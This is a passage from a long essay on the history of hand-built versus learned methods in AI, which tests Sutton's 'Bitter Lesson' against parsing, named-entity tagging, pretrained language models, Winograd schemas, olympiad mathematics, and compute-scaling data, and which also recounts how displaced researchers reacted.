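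Longer sentences are much worse. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, counted two analyses for "Put the block in the box on the table", five after adding "in the kitchen", and 14 with a fourth phrase. With *n* such phrases, the number is

(2*n*)! / (*n*! (*n* + 1)!)

where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For three phrases this is 720 / (6 × 24) = 5. Nine phrases give 4,862 analyses, and their own parser found every one.

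Developers wrote further rules to choose among the analyses. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Magerman, 1994) describes two such systems. PUNDIT accepted the first analysis that passed its checks on meaning, even if a better one would have come later. PROTEUS ranked the analyses with handwritten weights that favored, for example, attaching a phrase to the nearest candidate. As in rule-based translation, a change that corrected the analysis of a new sentence could break the analysis of an old one, and Magerman saw no reason to think the revisions would ever end.

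Hand-built grammars also had a problem with coverage. Linguists at Stanford began developing the English Resource Grammar in 1993. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues later tested it on 20,000 strings of ordinary written English in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*. The grammar then had 77 rules for combining phrases and about 10,500 dictionary entries. The dictionary covered every word in only 32 per cent of the strings. The grammar produced at least one analysis for 57 per cent of those, and a correct one for 83 per cent of the strings it could analyse. Multiplying the three figures gives a correct analysis for about 15 per cent of the sample.

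The test was harsh, because the grammar's developers had built it mainly for conversations about appointments and for emails about online shopping, where it usually covered more than 80 per cent of new text. Adding vocabulary was fairly easy. After researchers added words for an excerpt from tourist brochures, coverage rose above 90 per cent, but the grammar then produced an average of 187 analyses per sentence, for sentences that averaged 13 words. Adding missing constructions, such as the one in "He's a hell of a nice guy", took more work because each new rule had to fit with all the others.

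### Treebanks and statistical parsers

According to Jelinek, IBM's speech group had settled for trigrams after the linguist Stan Petrick told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but never made one. The group still believed grammar would help if a program could learn it from examples. In 1987 the group commissioned a *treebank*, a collection of sentences with their parse trees, from Lancaster University. IBM cared more about quantity than perfection and wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do the work.

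The Penn Treebank, which became the standard collection for English, used more expert labor. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz report that the four annotators in an early experiment all had graduate training in linguistics. By late 1992 the project had marked parts of speech in 4.9 million words and phrase structure in 2.9 million. To mark phrase structure, annotators corrected a rough analysis of each sentence produced by Fidditch, Donald Hindle's rule-based parser, so a hand-built system helped make the data that trained later parsers.

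The simplest way to learn from a treebank is to count how often each rule is used. If 150 of 1,000 verb phrases consist of a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, that rule gets a probability of 0.15. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The two trees for Groucho's sentence use the same rules except for the one that attaches "in my pajamas". If the rule for attaching it to a nominal has a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.15 for attaching it to a verb phrase, the tree in which the elephant wears the pajamas is more probable.

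Such a grammar would make the same choice in every sentence of this form, whatever the words. Magerman's examples show why a parser has to take account of the words. In "Print the file in the buffer", the last phrase belongs with "file", while in "Print the file on the printer" it belongs with "print".

Magerman's parser, SPATTER, did this with decision trees. At each step in building an analysis, it tested features of the surrounding words and phrases and used the results to estimate the probability of each option. It was compared with a grammar that Ezra Black, a linguist at IBM, had refined for most of a decade. On 1,473 test sentences, SPATTER scored 78 per cent and Black's grammar 69 per cent on a measure that penalises phrases that partly overlap those in the human analysis. Black had access to the same training data and had been working to maximise that score. But only about 35 per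 cent of SPATTER's analyses matched the human ones exactly.

Magerman had set out to show that linguists were not needed at all, but he decided he was wrong. His parser, SPATTER, could learn to handle a singular noun and still fail on the plural, because nobody had given it a feature that connected the two. He concluded that people were good at identifying relevant evidence but bad at combining it, so linguists should supply the features and the program should learn the weights. Statistical parsers followed roughly this approach for the next 15 years. In 2005, a parser by Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson scored 91.0 on the Penn Treebank, using about a million features generated from hand-chosen templates.

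### A feature list for recognising names

*Tagging* programs label individual words, for example with their parts of speech. TAGGIT, a rule-based part-of-speech tagger from 1971, labelled 77 per cent of a large collection of American English correctly, according to *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. In 1988 Kenneth Church applied a hidden Markov model to the same task, and Marcus and colleagues put his program's error rate at 3 to 5 per cent.

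Other taggers find the names of people, places and organisations. The same chapter lists the features that such a program typically used. Here they are for "Chicago" in "United Airlines Holding discussed the Chicago route":

| Feature | Value for "Chicago" |
|---|---|
| The word and its neighbors | the, Chicago, route |
| Their parts of speech | determiner, proper noun, noun |
| In a list of place names? | yes |
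| First letters, up to four | C, Ch, Chi, Chic |
| Last letters, up to four | o, go, ago, cago |
| Pattern of capitals | Xxxxxxx |
| Shortened pattern | Xx |

Training gave each combination of a feature and a label a weight, and the program chose the sequence of labels with the highest total. The program could learn that a capitalised word from the list of places is probably a location, but a person had to choose capitals and lists as features. In 2009 Ratinov and Roth reported that this approach achieved an *F1* score of 90.8 on CoNLL-2003, a standard test based on news stories, which was the best result at the time. F1 combines the share of real names that a program finds with the share of its answers that are right.

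### Word vectors

Ronan Collobert, Jason Weston and colleagues tried to do without such lists in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011). They used nearly the same network for four tasks and gave it little more than the words and their capitalisation. Each word had a *word vector* of 50 numbers, which training could adjust like any other weights. The network scored only 81.5 on CoNLL-2003 when it learned from labelled examples alone.

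The team then pretrained the vectors on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters. The network had to give a real snippet of text a higher score than the same snippet with its middle word replaced at random. Words that fit the same contexts ended up with similar vectors, so "France" was close to "Belgium" and "Austria". If the labelled examples showed that "France" was a place, the network could predict that "Belgium" was one too. Its score rose to 88.7. Adding a list of names raised it to 89.6, still below the best feature-based system. Networks without such lists did not overtake that system until 2016.

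In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which learned word vectors with much less computation than earlier methods, and researchers in many areas began to use the vectors. But each word had a single vector, so "bank" had the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues introduced in early 2018, solved this by running one language model forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then taking each word's vector from the models' internal states, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Adding ELMo vectors to existing systems improved results on all six tasks they tried, although each task still had its own system.

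### Predicting words

GPT (June 2018) and BERT (October 2018) replaced most of the separate systems. Both are transformers pretrained on unlabelled text, but their pretraining tasks differ.

OpenAI's GPT predicts the next word. Given "She poured the coffee into the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A trigram model would use only "into the", but GPT can also use "poured" and "coffee". If the next word is "cup" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If training raised the probability to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69.

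Google's BERT was trained to fill in gaps in text. Its developers selected 15 per cent of the words, hid most of these, and trained the network to recover them using the words on both sides. In "She poured the ___ into the cup", the words before the gap show that the missing word is a noun, and the words after it suggest a drink. This method suits analysis, where the whole sentence is available, while next-word prediction also lets a model write.

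Predicting words well requires some knowledge of grammar, word meanings and facts, and the text contains the right answers. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, roughly a thousand times as many as the Penn Treebank's annotators had parsed.

To adapt BERT to a task, developers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. The layer labels each word if the task is finding names, or marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage if the task is question answering. Neither task requires hand-designed features. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, made fine-tuning optional for many tasks, because a user could describe the task in words and give a few examples.

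### The scores, and what became of the tests

The table compares earlier systems with BERT. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the GLUE score averages results on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Earlier system | With BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, Penn Treebank (F1) | 91.0 (2005, chosen features) | 95.6 (2019) | no standard figure |
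| Names, CoNLL-2003 (F1) | 90.8 (2009, chosen features) | 92.8 (2018) | no standard figure |
| Questions, SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 51.0 (2016, chosen features) | 93.2 (2018) | 91.2 |
| GLUE (average score) | 68.9 (2018, networks with ELMo) | 80.5 (2018) | 87.1 |

Pretraining accounts for only part of the rise in question answering scores. Networks built only for SQuAD had already scored above 80, and the 93.2 came from several BERT models combined. The gain in parsing was small in absolute terms but halved the remaining error.

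Models passed the human score on GLUE in the summer of 2019, little more than a year after its release. Its creators had already prepared a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and models passed the human score on that in January 2021. These scores are weaker evidence of understanding than the tests' names suggest. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages without changing the answers, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36. Those systems were older than BERT, but the experiment showed how far a program could get on SQuAD by matching words. Better parsers, meanwhile, mattered to fewer people because translation and question-answering programs no longer needed parse trees as an intermediate step.

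### Common sense by hand and from text

Some knowledge, such as that a large object won't fit in a small box, seemed too basic for anyone to write in a newspaper or an encyclopedia. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic from which a program could draw conclusions. Lenat hoped that with enough of it Cyc could read and learn the rest for itself. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Its developers rarely tested it on public benchmarks, so outsiders could not tell how much common sense it had.

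Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that seemed to require such knowledge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", a program must say what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a rule such as "choose the first noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Good pairs were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original set, managed about three an hour.

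The only contest took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90 per cent and came close to human accuracy. The best score was 58 per cent, but this famous figure needs some qualification:

- The 60 questions were ambiguous pronouns, mostly from books and articles, and not Winograd schemas. The schemas were for a second round, which no program reached.
- Random guessing would have scored 44 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, since some questions had more than two possible answers.
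- Quan Liu's winning systems scored 58 per cent only after the organisers corrected punctuation in the input files, as Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report. Before that, no entry scored above 48 per cent.

Liu's systems used neural networks. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, and according to Kocijan and colleagues, the developers of these systems had put in only what the published examples required. On new questions, these programs did no better than chance. Cyc, Lenat's large collection of facts, did not take part, so the contest is stronger evidence against small, improvised collections than against Cyc.

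Language models offered another method, which did not require anyone to enter facts about trophies or suitcases. A program can replace "it" with each candidate and choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability, "the trophy is too large" or "the suitcase is too large". In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google used this method to answer 63.7 per cent of a standard set of 273 schema sentences correctly. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent by fine-tuning a model on similar problems. By November another group had reached 90.1 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

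The test's creators did not conclude that the models had common sense. Annotators found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association alone. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired; people repair roofs far more often than trees. The sentences had also been on the web since 2011, so models may have been trained on them. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for this exposure, for word associations and for lenient scoring, the models' accuracy dropped considerably. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

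These objections weaken the 90 per cent as a measure of common sense, but they do not favour the hand-built approach, because its entries could have used the same associations and published sentences. Language models have also become far more capable since 2019, so a test from that period provides little evidence for or against common sense in current models.

### Grammar inside the networks

BERT seems to have learned a good deal of grammar without being given any rules. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained small classifiers to read linguistic information from its layers. Parts of speech were easiest to recover from the early layers, followed in later layers by phrase structure, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. Engineers had arranged the separate programs in earlier language-processing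 systems in much the same order.

In the same year, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for whole grammatical trees in BERT's vectors. These trees can directly link words that are not adjacent, such as "keys" and "are" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are old". Hewitt and Manning found a single linear transformation of the vectors that brought linked words close together. From the resulting distances, they recovered about 82 per cent of the links in test sentences, compared with about 60 per cent for a network with random weights. In 2024 Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues extended the method to use angles as well as distances, which let them also recover the type and direction of each link.

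A probe learns from a treebank, so it might pick up some of the grammar itself, and a network can contain information that it never uses. Samuel Marks and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2024 by switching off internal features of language models and seeing how their predictions changed. Some of the features that mattered for choosing between "is" and "are" tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. This shows that the models use grammatical information in this case, but not that they store anything like a linguist's full set of rules.

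### Where grammars and features remain

The English Resource Grammar is still growing. Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, reported on its coverage 30 years after the project began. Unlike a language model, the grammar gives linguists an explicit theory of English that they can check rule by rule. Researchers also use treebanks as the standard when they probe what networks have learned.

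In industry, hand-built tools survive mainly where a task is narrow and someone must be able to explain or correct each decision. According to the January 2026 draft of *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, commercial programs for finding names often combine lists and rules with a smaller amount of learning. Its survey evidence is from 2013, so the balance has probably shifted since. But Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, still uses handwritten patterns and checksums for items such as credit card numbers, alongside a learned recogniser for names. The grammar checker LanguageTool still relies on thousands of handwritten rules.

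Context-free grammars, the type that produced two readings of Groucho's sentence, are now also used in language-model software. A program that passes a model's output to a database needs every bracket and comma in the right place. Since August 2025, developers using OpenAI's GPT-5 have been able to supply a grammar for the required format, and the software blocks any next word or symbol that would violate the grammar. Coverage and ambiguity cause little trouble here, because the developer decides what the language contains.

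## How fast the engineered methods were overtaken

Convolutional networks could read handwritten zip codes in 1989, but they did not beat the best engineered systems at recognising photographs until 2012. In 2014, nearly every team in the ImageNet contest used them. Each of the other fields has three similar dates. The *demonstration* is the year a program using the general method first did the task, or a small version of it. The *first win* is when such a program first beat the best engineered system on a shared test. The *exit* is the point by which purely engineered systems had left the top ranks.

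| Contest | Demonstration | First win | Exit | Years to first win | Years from win to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: full-width search against hand-built move selection | 1973 | 1973 | After 1983 | 0 | More than 10 |
| Chess: learned against handwritten evaluation | 1995 | 2017 | 2020 | 22 | 3 |
| Backgammon: learned against handwritten evaluation | 1989 | 1989 | Early 1990s | 0 | About 3 |
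| Go: playouts against handwritten evaluation | 1993 | 2006 | By 2012 | 13 | Up to 6 |
| Speech: hidden Markov models against rules | 1975 | By 1990 | Early 1990s | Up to 15 | About 2 |
| Vision: learned against designed features | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 23 | 2 |
| Translation: statistics against rules | 1992 | 2005 | 2007 at Google, later elsewhere | 13 | 2 or more |
| Names in text: networks against chosen features | 2011 | 2016 | About 2018 | 5 | 2 |

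Most of these dates depend on a judgement. Neurogammon won its tournament in 1989, but if BKG was still the strongest hand-built program, the first win was TD-Gammon's, two or three years later. The Go date is for the small board. In 1992 Candide already wrote more fluent English than SYSTRAN, but it conveyed less of the meaning. The table leaves out contests in which both sides learned from data, such as the one between neural and phrase-based translation, where the neural systems moved ahead in only about two years.

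### Long waits and quick endings

In five of the eight contests, more than ten years passed between the demonstration and the first win. After that win, the engineered systems usually dropped out of the top ranks within two or three years. Sutton expects the extra computation to arrive only slightly after a typical research project ends, but most of these waits were several times as long as such a project. A team could have started a three-year project on designed image features in any year from 1989 to 2009 and finished before AlexNet, so most of those researchers chose well by the standards of their own projects.

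Teams that started in 2010 or 2011 had little warning, because contest results show only the best methods of that year, and engineered features were still winning and improving. Chess developers had more warning, because programs with learned evaluation reached master and then grandmaster strength in the two years before AlphaZero.

Speech recognition changed in stages, and the handwritten pronunciation dictionary remained in use through two of them. A single network without such a dictionary first beat Google's conventional system in 2018, 43 years after Dragon. In backgammon, PureTD, which had no hand-made features, came about 35 years after the first TD-Gammon. Hand-built parts can therefore remain in use for decades after the last purely engineered system is gone.

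Some hybrids did not lead to the next method. One of the systems that shared first place in English-to-German translation in 2015 combined statistics with grammatical trees. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) lists such attempts to model syntax, and others to model meaning, among the work that neural translation made unnecessary.

The two immediate wins have explanations specific to each game. In chess, the programmers who wrote the leading selective program abandoned selective search themselves. In backgammon, few people seem to have been building rival programs.

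### How closely progress follows computing power

Sutton's explanation for all these dates is cheaper computation. Thompson and colleagues tested how well it fits chess, Go and three practical fields: weather forecasting, predicting how proteins fold, and oil exploration. They collected records of how well programs performed and how much computing power they used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. For chess the line is

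Elo rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A program that examines a million positions per second should have a rating of about 2,530, and one that examines ten million should have about 2,772.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
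| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

Any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The third column therefore doesn't show that computing power caused most of the progress, though it seems to in every field except Go. To address this, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the change from each observation to the next (last column). The link becomes much weaker in most fields, and for weather forecasts four to seven days ahead it is no longer statistically significant. Protein folding is the exception, but that result is based on four changes between five systems.

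Thompson and colleagues call this a harsh test, because programmers need time to make use of new hardware. The chess result is also hard to trust. The main analysis has 31 observations and the analysis of changes has 82, so the two can't come from the same set of programs. The typical error in the analysis of changes is 1,767 Elo points, far more than the difference between a casual player and a grandmaster. The 3 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that computing power mattered little.

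Their case for cause and effect relies less on these statistics than on experiments within each field. US government forecasters, for example, let a calculation run for two hours instead of one to see whether a machine twice as fast would improve the forecast. In chess, the versions of Belle that played each other differed only in search depth.

The larger problem is that Thompson and colleagues count computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so their figures cannot separate the effect of better hardware from that of better algorithms. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Old chess programs also play much better on modern machines.

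### Separating hardware, data and ideas

A few experiments held more of the conditions constant. When Stockfish adopted its neural network, it gained 93 Elo points on the same hardware. By the formula above, that gain is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much computing power. KataGo's estimated fiftyfold saving in computation came from better techniques, some of them specific to Go.

In speech recognition, a deep network clearly beat Gaussian mixtures trained on the same telephone calls. However, the network had an advantage in computation, because its training depended on graphics chips.

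In machine translation, whether neural or phrase-based systems performed better depended on the amount of training text. Better settings later reduced the amount that neural systems needed.

Computer vision comes closest to fitting Sutton's explanation. The main ideas in AlexNet dated from the 1980s, which suggests that most of the 23-year wait was for labelled pictures and faster chips. But faster chips would not have been enough without ImageNet, and the price of computing does not explain why Fei-Fei Li's group decided to build it. In Go, programmers had random playouts in 1993 but did not combine them with a growing search tree until 2006, so at least part of the delay was due to a missing idea.

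### What researchers published

Publications show when researchers turned to a method, rather than when it began to win contests. Bob Moore and Frederick Jelinek independently surveyed the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) plots both sets of counts, which show a dramatic shift towards learning from data. It also cites David Hall and colleagues' analysis of 16,500 papers, which dates the start of the shift to 1988. That year, Kenneth Church published a statistical tagger that was part of the shift, and the IBM group published an early paper on statistical translation.

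Statistical tagging already worked in 1988, but statistical translation did not beat the leading rule-based system until 2005, long after researchers had switched to statistical methods. Church thinks the most immediate reason for the switch was the sudden availability of large amounts of text. Funding had also collapsed in the late 1980s, which made researchers receptive to modest tasks with dependable results.

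In computer vision, publications shifted after the results did. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) randomly sampled 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading meeting in the field. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions drawn from Sutton's essay. Scores for preferring learning to engineering, and for methods that improve with more computation, rose over the two decades. The rise was fastest between 2015 and 2020, after engineered features had already left the top of the ImageNet contest.

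The scores also predicted citations better for a few years. Among papers of the same year, a paper's total score explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in citations up to 2014, 17 per cent in 2015, and 13 per cent in both 2016 and 2017. From 2018 it explained only 0 to 9 per cent, possibly because most papers by then followed the new approach, so doing so no longer set a paper apart.

Scores for preferring search to handwritten rules did not rise similarly. That fits the history of vision, where search played little part, but the measure is doubtful. The instructions to the models listed gradient descent, the standard method of learning, as a kind of search. In a worked example, a model gave the paper that introduced the transformer 8 out of 10 for search on the grounds that attention "can be considered a form of search".

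Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to check the scores against, and abstracts from one conference leave out much of the field. The models may also have learned from later writing which papers turned out to matter. The rising scores for learning are believable because they are consistent with the contest results, but they add little independent evidence that learning worked better.

### Olympiad mathematics

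General methods overtook engineered ones again six years after Sutton's essay, this time at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO gives school students six problems over two days and awards up to seven points for each proof, for a maximum of 42.

Programs first became good at the geometry problems using hand-built methods. In the 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün developed a way to prove geometric theorems with algebra. A program using his method gives every point coordinates and writes the assumptions and the claim as polynomial equations. It then divides the claim's polynomial by those of the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps for degenerate figures such as triangles with no area.

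Suppose a circle of radius 1 has a diameter from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and (*x*, *y*) is another point on the circle. The assumption is *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0. The lines from this point to the ends of the diameter meet at a right angle if (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) + *y*² = 0. The left side expands to *x*² + *y*² − 1, so dividing it by the assumption's polynomial leaves no remainder, and the angle is a right angle. The method involves no learning, and all its power comes from a mathematician's understanding of the problem.

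DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applied geometric rules to derive whatever followed from the known facts. When it got stuck, the language model suggested an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a second version of AlphaGeometry worked alongside AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad, and together they finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. Systems of this period depended heavily on such checking, both to produce training data and to guide their searches.

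In 2025, general language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). AFP (2025) reported that Google's model finished within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours per session. Google's systems had needed two to three days the year before.

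The two years had different problems, so the comparison is not exact. The organisers also told AFP that they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes DeepMind as saying that it gave the model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. Those hints are hand-built knowledge, though far less of it than a geometry engine contains.

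A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) both announced perfect scores of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. In separate tests, the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 produced complete proofs for all six problems.

NVIDIA's entry used no formal checker or other outside tools, and Moshkov and colleagues describe how it worked:

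1. Three versions of one language model write 384 proofs of each problem. Eight different prompts suggest strategies, such as proving smaller results first or looking for counterexamples.
2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks.
3. If no proof passes, the models revise up to 16 of the best ones in response to the judges' criticisms. The search stops after at most eight rounds.
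4. All three versions mark the finalists, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

The program searches for proofs, using learned judgement both to propose and to assess them. It scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and further computation during the remaining hours of the contest brought no improvement. In development tests, doubling the number of attempts by one version of the model added little, but adding a second version solved new problems.

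The models themselves put NVIDIA's total at about 32 points, because they gave too much credit to proofs of two problems for which the official graders awarded one point each. A second group of model judges made the same mistake. A formal checker would have rejected a proof with a missing step, which helps to explain why researchers still build hybrids, in which a language model finds the proof and hand-built logic checks it. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons informally, has a computer check a formal proof, and then uses a further judge to check that the formal proof covers the whole argument. In *MechGeo* (2026), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol took about 82 minutes to prove the 2026 geometry problem in 569 lines of formal code.

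### Cases chosen for their outcome

Sutton presents his cases as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late. Because he chose them as examples, they can show that general methods overtook hand-built ones, and how, but not how often this happens.

The same general methods had failed earlier in the same fields. According to Church, learning from data was at its height in the 1950s, then lost favor after Noam Chomsky criticised n-grams in 1957 and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised neural networks in 1969. Someone looking back at the history of language processing in 1975 might well have concluded that rules work better than statistics. Church saw the field swing between the two approaches every couple of decades and suggested, with a question mark, that rules might return in the 2010s, but the field turned to neural networks instead.

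A defender of Sutton can argue that the early attempts failed because computers were too slow, and AlexNet supports this. But the same explanation could be given for any failure, and it doesn't help a researcher choose among general methods. Gaussian mixtures and phrase-based translation also learned from data, and both were overtaken. A researcher who chose learning in 1995 could easily have spent the next 15 years on one of them.

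Weather forecasting was a stronger challenge for decades, because it had plenty of computing power and its hand-built knowledge kept improving. Its models consist largely of physics equations that people wrote from their understanding of the atmosphere. Between 1956 and 2017, Thompson and colleagues report, the computing power of the US forecasting service grew nearly a trillionfold, and the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Unlike the handwritten value of a chess piece, these equations gain a great deal from faster computers, which can apply the same physics on a finer grid. Each halving of the grid spacing in three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

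Even there, learned models such as DeepMind's GraphCast have beaten leading physics-based forecasts on many measures since 2023. These models learned from records of past weather that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct. Weather forecasting may turn out to be another case of Sutton's pattern, though one that took more than half a century to emerge.

Events after March 2019 are better evidence than Sutton's examples, because he could not have chosen them for their outcome. They include Stockfish's switch to a learned evaluation function, the success of vision transformers and the olympiad results. These events are still not a fair sample, because successes attract more attention than failures. A fair test would list every task that had a shared benchmark in, say, 1990 and record which kind of method leads on each today. The random sample of vision papers was not selected by outcome,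 but it measures what researchers wrote about rather than which programs worked.

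## How the displaced researchers responded

Sutton briefly describes the chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge, writing that they "were not good losers". They objected that brute-force search might have won this time but was not a general strategy, and that people did not play chess that way. Reviews, letters, obituaries and surveys show a wider range of reactions, in chess and elsewhere. These sources overrepresent people who stayed in the field and became prominent, because researchers who quietly moved to other work left few records.

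### Hostile reviewers

In 1988 IBM's translation group submitted a paper on its first results to Coling, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek quotes part of an anonymous review dated 1 March. The reviewer noted that Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949 and claimed that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. "The crude force of computers is not science," the reviewer added, and judged the paper outside the conference's scope.

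The quoted part of the review does not criticise IBM's results. A verdict from 1950 was also poor evidence, because nobody then had millions of translated sentences in electronic form. Despite the review, the proceedings of Coling 1988 include the group's paper *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, so the organisers either overruled the reviewer or accepted another version.

Yann LeCun met similar resistance in computer vision. On a slide in his *Deep Learning & Convolutional Networks In Vision*, he marked one piece of work on learned features "rejected by every conference, 2008-2009". In 2012 he withdrew a paper from CVPR, the leading vision conference, and wrote to one of its organisers that the reviews were so ridiculous that he could not begin a reply without insulting the reviewers. His group's method labelled every part of a scene, beat all published results on three standard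 tests and ran about ten times faster than its rivals. The reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. LeCun said he would stop submitting to vision conferences until enough reviewers took an interest in learned features.

The paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which a machine learning conference published that summer. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the vision conference rejected one of LeCun's papers because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. If they mean the same paper, LeCun withdrew it before the conference made a final decision.

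According to CVPR, LeCun had been program chair of the same conference in 2006, so he was not an outsider. The 2012 meeting also included a full-day tutorial, *Deep Learning Methods for Vision* (Fergus, Lee and colleagues, 2012), four months before AlexNet's win. According to its announcement, many successful systems were built on SIFT and HOG, but researchers had found it difficult to design features for anything more complex than edges. Some of the conference's organisers were therefore interested in deep learning even though it had hostile reviewers.

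### Winning without understanding

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed a book on computer chess a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In his review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he described the match as the culmination of 22 years of engineering and "a major sporting event". The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics experiments. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies to win races (quoted in HiLobrow, *Chess Match*, 2010).

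Before Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1989) had objected in a draft paper that chess programming rarely pursued scientific aims and that Deep Thought needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. But he had a stake in the argument, because in 1966 and 1967 a selective program he had worked on with MIT students lost 3–1 to a full-width program from Kronrod's institute in Moscow.

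McCarthy wanted chess research to reveal how intelligence works. In an example reproduced on Chess Programming Wiki, he described the computer scientist Barbara Liskov's study of what chess books teach about winning certain endgames. She found that the books teach readers to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than giving them a procedure to follow. McCarthy thought AI would need qualitative comparisons of this kind.

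John McCarthy was right that Deep Blue's methods would not carry over to every game, since fast alpha-beta search did little for Go. He was less accurate about why Go programs were weak. In an online introduction to AI, he suggested that a player has to divide the board into parts, analyse each separately and then work out how they interact, but AlphaGo later beat the best players without anyone programming that division.

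Hans Berliner is hard to class as a loser, because he had criticised planning programs for searching too little. Slashdot's *Behind Deep Blue*, a review of Hsu's book, describes Berliner's rivalry at Carnegie Mellon with the graduate students who built Deep Thought. Berliner also worked on making search more efficient. His B* algorithm, listed among the papers in Chessprogramming wiki's *Hans Berliner*, gives each move an optimistic and a pessimistic value. If one move is worth between 2 and 5 and every other move is worth at most 1, the program stops, because further search cannot change its choice.

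Some of the winners would have agreed with McCarthy that their work was engineering. According to Slashdot's review, several early members of the Deep Blue team had a low opinion of AI, and the book under review quotes one blunt dismissal of the field.

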